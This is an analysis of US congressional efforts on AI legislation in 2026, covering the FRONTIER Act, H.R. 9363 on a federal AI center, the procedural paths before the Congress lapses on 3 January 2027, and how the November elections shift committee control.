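Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had called the June ban on state laws a "generational mistake", raised a different objection to the bill. Companies would weigh a dangerous model's benefits against its risks themselves, although they have a strong incentive to release it. The group gave the sponsors credit for letting the government halt a release. Its objection is fair. Licensed auditors would make the same comparison for the largest developers, but a smaller developer would decide alone, and the government would have to show an imminent catastrophic risk to overrule it.

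TechNet, an industry group, welcomed the bill's introduction as part of a continuing conversation but did not promise to support it. Franklin, one of the Republican sponsors, responded to the usual business complaint by stressing that the bill applies only to "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models.

The White House was skeptical in June of strict requirements for companies, and in September Trump chose a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. The FRONTIER Act would make similar promises enforceable. The administration, which had rejected mandatory licensing, might also be suspicious of the act's registration rule, under which a large developer would have to file a statement and pay a fee to operate a frontier model. But the government could not refuse the registration, so it isn't a license in the usual sense.

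### The bills in the autumn

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, and in early September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action after that. H.R. 9363 was further along. The Science Committee had approved it 29 to 0 in June, but the full House had not yet voted on it.

Members of both parties were getting impatient. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that in mid-September some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to postpone a recess until the House had passed AI safeguards. Two days later, seven Democrats and three Republicans, including Obernolte, asked House leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. In their letter, described in Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), they called the recent incidents "warning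 shots". Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee signed it, although both had rejected the June draft.

The letter cited "dozens" of bipartisan bills that committees had already reported. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) gave a smaller count on 17 September and found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. No member had voted against H.R. 9363 in committee, so the obstacle was getting floor time, which the House leadership controls.

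In early December, federal rules for AI developers were still only a prospect. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) listed a federal standard among the possible results of the November elections. Obernolte had said in June that he would divide the Great American AI Act, and its main parts had since moved into separate bills.

### The deadline of 3 January

The 119th Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027. Any bill that the House and Senate have not both passed in the same form by then lapses. A member can reintroduce it in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and goes back to committee. The Science Committee's 29-0 vote for H.R. 9363 would then have no formal effect, though it would still help supporters argue for the bill.

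A bill that passed both chambers in the last days of the Congress could become law slightly later, because the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign it. If Congress has adjourned for good before those ten days end, he can block the bill by not signing it, and Congress cannot override him.

The House can pass a short, uncontroversial bill quickly under suspension of the rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes and requires a two-thirds majority. This procedure would suit H.R. 9363, and the sponsors could also use it to put a higher authorization into the text if House leaders agreed. The Senate can pass a bill in minutes if no senator objects, but a single objection forces a slower process, and in 2024 a few Republican holdouts were enough to stop Obernolte's earlier bill.

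The Senate also has a bill for the center, S. 3952, sponsored by Todd Young and Maria Cantwell. It differs from H.R. 9363 in funding and duration, so one chamber would have to accept the other's version or the two would have to negotiate a new one.

The FRONTIER Act has much less chance of passing this way. It imposes penalties, displaces state laws and lets the commerce secretary shut down a product, any of which would be enough for a senator to object. Its more realistic route before January is to be attached to the annual defense bill or another bill that Congress has to pass, an approach Obernolte tried in 2024. Negotiators have usually been wary of such additions, and they dropped a ban on state AI laws from the defense bill in December 2025.

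The center itself can stay open in 2027 without any of these bills, as long as it gets money.

### What the elections change

Smith reports that the Democrats are set to control both the House and the Senate from January. The majority party chairs every committee, so Babin will no longer chair the Science Committee and Obernolte will no longer chair his subcommittee. Obernolte has influenced AI legislation partly by holding hearings and partly by bargaining with Democrats, and in a Democratic House he would have only the bargaining left.

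Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, would be the natural choice to succeed Babin as chair. She supported H.R. 9363 and wanted more money for the center, so the change would not necessarily hurt the bill. Democrats will also control Energy and Commerce, the main committee for the FRONTIER Act, where Trahan already sits. Trahan may have to compete with Lieu and Foushee, whose party commission promised its own AI framework by the end of 2026.

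Ted Cruz, who helped block the 2024 bills, will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. Cantwell, who chaired the committee in 2024, is the obvious candidate to replace him. She has twice introduced a bill to write the center into law, so the proposal has a better chance in the next Senate than it had in this one.

The old majorities remain in charge until 3 January, but the election results have changed each party's reasons to wait. Republicans who want a national standard have a reason to settle now, because the next House may offer them weaker limits on state laws. Democrats have a reason to delay the FRONTIER Act, since they could write a stricter bill in the spring. They have much less to gain by delaying H.R. 9363, which both parties already support.

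Waiting has drawbacks for Democrats too. Trump will still be president in 2027, so a stricter bill would need either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. It would also need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, which means Democrats would have to negotiate with some of the same people.
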